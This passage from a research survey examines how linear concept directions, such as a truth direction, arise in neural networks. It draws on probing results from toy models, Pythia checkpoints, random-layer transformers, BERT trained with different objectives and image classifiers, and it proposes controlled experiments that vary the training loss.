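The normalization turns this difference in length into a linear one. Suppose the coefficients are all 1 and the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. At the attribute, the hidden state also contains the attribute's embedding and a vector for its position. The squared length is then 2 for a true statement and 3 for a false one, because the attention layer averages over two tokens and halves each of the four remaining vectors. The position vector has the same length in every case before normalization. Afterwards, its length is 1/√2, or 0.71, for true statements and 1/√3, or 0.58, for false ones, so a linear probe can separate them with a threshold of 0.65.

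Without the normalization, no linear probe could separate the true statements from the false ones. The hidden state would be the sum of one term for the subject and another for the attribute, so the vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" would add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". Because the totals would be equal, a linear score could not be above a threshold for both true statements and below it for both false ones.

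The normalization also helps the model predict. Shorter hidden states are divided by a smaller number, so the scores for the last token become larger after a true statement and the softmax becomes more confident. The concept direction here comes from a hidden property of the text that affects how confident the model should be, whereas in the log-odds theorems it comes from matching pairs of output words.

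### Two phases of learning, and the check on real models

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer model with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At this stage, it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false statement. After about 7,500 batches, truth abruptly became linearly decodable, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false statements. As the theory predicts, a probe could separate true from false only after the normalization.

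When the share of true examples rose to 99.9%, the truth direction appeared later. When every example was true, it did not appear in a model with trainable attention, which learned to ignore the first statement. The architecture, the softmax and the prediction task were the same in both cases. The next-token softmax was therefore not enough to produce the truth direction, and the text also had to make truth useful for prediction.

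There is limited evidence that false claims cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. But this label marks events that an article describes as not having happened. A truthful article can contain many such events, so the clustering of these labels does not show that false claims cluster.

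Tests on Llama-3-8B support the behavioral prediction more directly. Putting two false sentences, rather than two true ones, before a factual sentence reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.6. Linear probes separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. Adding the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, so the model's predictions depend on this direction.

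The most relevant test of the direction's origin used checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each input consisted of several factual statements, and a probe classified the earlier ones as true or false.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.667 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.759 |
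| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Decoding truth from the untrained network worked no better than guessing. The network has no store of facts to compare a statement with, so truth is harder to decode from it than part of speech is. Training clearly made truth decodable here, although the untrained network (step 0) is only one draw of random weights.

In Pythia, the two phases were much less distinct than in the small model. Probe scores rose while Pythia was still learning facts, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization made truth linearly decodable. The signal grew gradually over many layers. Their small model therefore shows one way next-token prediction can create a linear concept, but not how Pythia created one.

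### Training only the input and output matrices

Another approach uses the next-token loss but prevents most of the network from learning. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, divided a transformer's weights into the embeddings E, the layers F and the unembedding U. Ordinary training adjusts all of them to minimize the loss:

minimize over E, F, U: −Σ log p(next token | previous tokens; E, F, U)

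Embedding-only training adjusts E and U to minimize the same sum, while F keeps its random initial values. E includes one vector for each token and one for each position.

They tried this on four tasks: adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 199, recalling the value paired with a marker earlier in a sequence, adding two 10-digit numbers, and deciding whether parentheses were balanced. The table gives the median test accuracy in percent over ten random starts. The networks had two layers, with hidden states of 1,024 numbers in every column except the last, which used 16.

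| Task | Only U trained | E and U trained | All weights trained | E and U trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with remainder | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 1.3 |
| Finding a value | 17.7 | 100 | 100 | 7.5 |
| Adding 10-digit numbers | 27.3 | 100 | 100 | 26.6 |
| Balancing parentheses | 92.3 | 100 | 92.3 | 87.3 |

Training only U amounts to fitting a linear probe to the last hidden state of an untrained network, with the next token as the label. This did badly on three of the four tasks. When E was also trained, the same random layers were enough to solve all four. An untrained network can therefore get a low probe score even if its layers can perform a useful computation, because the inputs may not be in a form those layers can use.

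The softmax identity helps explain the result. Training can change the log-odds of two tokens, (uᵢ − uⱼ) · h, without changing the weights in the middle layers, either by adjusting the unembedding vectors or by changing h through the embeddings. A model can therefore match the correct next-token probabilities even if training never changed those layers, so a good fit alone does not show that training organized them.

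The middle hidden states still change in these experiments because different embeddings enter the random layers, so a linear concept in a middle layer could come entirely from E. Zhong and Andreas found that the embeddings for modular addition formed circles, as they do in fully trained models. On the value-finding task, the random layers produced attention patterns like the "induction heads" described in trained networks. But Zhong and Andreas did not fit probes for concepts or measure whether difference vectors were parallel, so these experiments do not show whether these networks have the same linear structure as fully trained ones.

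Training only the embeddings also has limits. On a task that required learning arbitrary associations between numbers, a fully trained network learned 80.5% of them, while a network with random layers and trained embeddings learned only 4.5%. The random network had fewer weights to train, which explains some of the difference, but it also stored less per trainable weight (0.41 bits compared with 2.88).

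Language was also harder than the small tasks. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, fully trained models reached a loss of 1.35 on simple children's stories, while a network with random layers and hidden states of 512 numbers reached 2.64. A loss of 2.64 is equivalent to choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.35 to choosing among about four. A fully trained network with hidden states of 32 numbers did about as well as the random one. The random network's text was mostly grammatical, but its stories made little sense.

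The networks with random layers seem to succeed by confining their hidden states to a few directions in which those layers already compute something useful. In the four-layer language models, the ten largest principal components explained 32% of the variance at the last layer with random layers and 18% with trained ones. Random networks were also poor at imitating other small transformers once the target's hidden states had more than about 12 to 16 dimensions. Ordinary language probably requires too many different computations for this approach, so changing the middle layers would reduce the loss.

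A network with trained embeddings and frozen random layers would be a useful additional baseline for probing. Its embeddings would be trained to fit the random layers, unlike in some studies, which place a trained model's embeddings under random layers. If a fully trained model still had more linear structure in its middle layers, the difference would come from training those layers.

### The same network with other training objectives

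The most direct way to test the objective is to replace it. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn about …*, trained BERT on the same 2.7 billion tokens with five objectives:

- predicting a hidden word, as in ordinary BERT training;
- detecting words that had been shuffled or replaced;
- predicting only the first character of a hidden word, with 29 classes;
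- adding up the character codes of a hidden word and predicting the remainder after division by five;
- predicting one of five labels assigned to hidden words at random.

They then fitted probes for nine of the sentence properties devised by Conneau and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in percent for the largest model. The scores for an untrained BERT come from an earlier study.

| Property | Untrained | Hidden word | Altered words | First character | Character codes | Random labels |
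|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 63.8 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 72.1 |
| Number of the subject | 67.4 | 87.4 | 88.7 | 88.9 | 89.1 | 74.3 |
| Swapped words | 50.1 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 82.7 | 68.9 |
| Average of all nine | 58.2 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 67.3 |

Training to predict a remainder computed from character codes raised the average by 18.0 points over the untrained network, and training to predict the actual word raised it by 18.3. A study that tested only ordinary BERT could easily have credited the whole gain to word prediction. The remainder task has only five output classes, so the log-odds theorems have no pairs of output words from which to derive a direction for tense, but a probe could still decode tense just as well.

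However, the two objectives are more alike than they seem. A word's letters determine its first character and its remainder, so a model that can guess the hidden word can also predict either one. Predicting them well requires much of the same knowledge about context as predicting the word. The results suggest that these probe scores don't require a softmax over the whole vocabulary, but not that word prediction is irrelevant.

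With random labels, which remove that connection, the gain fell to 9.1 points. When trained on random labels, though, the two smaller models scored within 1.9 and 1.5 points of the same models trained to predict hidden words. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the models learn which words occur together whatever the objective. Another possibility is that the smaller models would score well even without training, but the study did not test untrained versions of them.

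These probes were nonlinear, so they also cannot show whether the properties were represented linearly. They read only the hidden state of a special token at the start of the sentence, the table reports the best layer for each property, and there were no control tasks. The scores therefore show how well a flexible probe could recover a property, not how the middle layers represented it.

Image models allow a comparison without the softmax itself. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, with nine loss functions. One used a sigmoid, which gives every class its own yes-or-no probability. Another used squared error, which pushes the scores directly toward target values.

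One study compared the hidden layers of image networks using centered kernel alignment, which tabulates how similar each pair of images is in each network and takes the cosine between the two tables. Networks trained with different losses had very similar representations through most of their depth, with consistent differences only in the last third. If language models behaved the same way, replacing the softmax would mostly affect the layers near the output, where the log-odds theorems apply, and leave the middle layers largely unchanged.

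Kornblith and colleagues tested linear decodability only at the last hidden layer. They fitted linear classifiers to that layer's activations on other image datasets, and also used a nearest-neighbor classifier. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training loss | Original task | Types of food, linear | Models of car, linear | Models of car, neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 28.9 |
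| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 26.7 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 9.1 |

Softmax did best on the new tasks, but sigmoid was close behind, so linear decodability does not require normalizing the probabilities across classes. Squared error did far worse, although its accuracy on the original task was about the same. The neighbor method also did worse with squared error, which suggests that the last layer had lost detail about differences within the original classes, not just encoded it nonlinearly.

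The similarity of the middle layers is weaker evidence than it looks. Centered kernel alignment depends mostly on the directions with the most variance, so two networks could score highly and still differ in how they represent a concept that accounts for little of the variance. It also compares entire representations and doesn't test whether any particular concept is represented linearly.

According to *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), most earlier work on linear concepts studied classifiers or generative models. The paper studies networks that learn to recognize individual animals from the distances between image representations, and describes the origin of linear concepts under that objective as largely unexplored.

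A comparison within one network can at least show whether its linear structure matches what is useful for prediction. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes scored only 62% to 75% on whether a stone was black or white, but 99% on whether it belonged to the player about to move. The two labels contain the same information once that player's color is known, but the label based on whose turn it is is more useful for predicting legal moves because the same rule applies to both players. Probing an untrained copy would show whether the input or the architecture already made that label easier to decode.

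### Separating the softmax from the rest of training

No published study appears to have trained the same next-token language model with and without a softmax and then compared the linear structure of its middle layers. Such an experiment would also have to separate the softmax from the linear output layer beneath it. With a sigmoid for each token, the model's log-odds for "king" being the next token, as opposed to any other token, are

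log [p(king) / (1 − p(king))] = u(king) · h

and subtracting the same expression for "queen" gives (u(king) − u(queen)) · h, exactly as with the softmax. Squared error also uses scores that are linear in h. Similar results for all three losses would therefore be evidence against a special role for the softmax, but the linear output layer could still be responsible.

| Change to the training | What stays the same | What a difference in the middle layers would point to |
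|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid or squared error instead of softmax | Text, prediction targets, linear output layer | The output function and its loss |
| Small nonlinear network before the token scores | Text, prediction targets, softmax | A linear path from the last probed layer to the scores |
| Random labels as prediction targets | Text, layers, softmax | The need to predict the text |
| Text with its word order shuffled | Vocabulary, word frequencies, softmax | The order of words in the text |
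| Random layers kept frozen | Text, prediction targets, softmax | Learning in the middle layers |

All the versions should start from the same random weights so that they share one untrained baseline, and the experimenter should repeat the whole set with several seeds. A model that trains poorly under squared error might have less linear structure simply because it has learned less. Comparing checkpoints at equal next-token accuracy, as well as at equal numbers of training steps, would help separate this effect from the effect of the loss.
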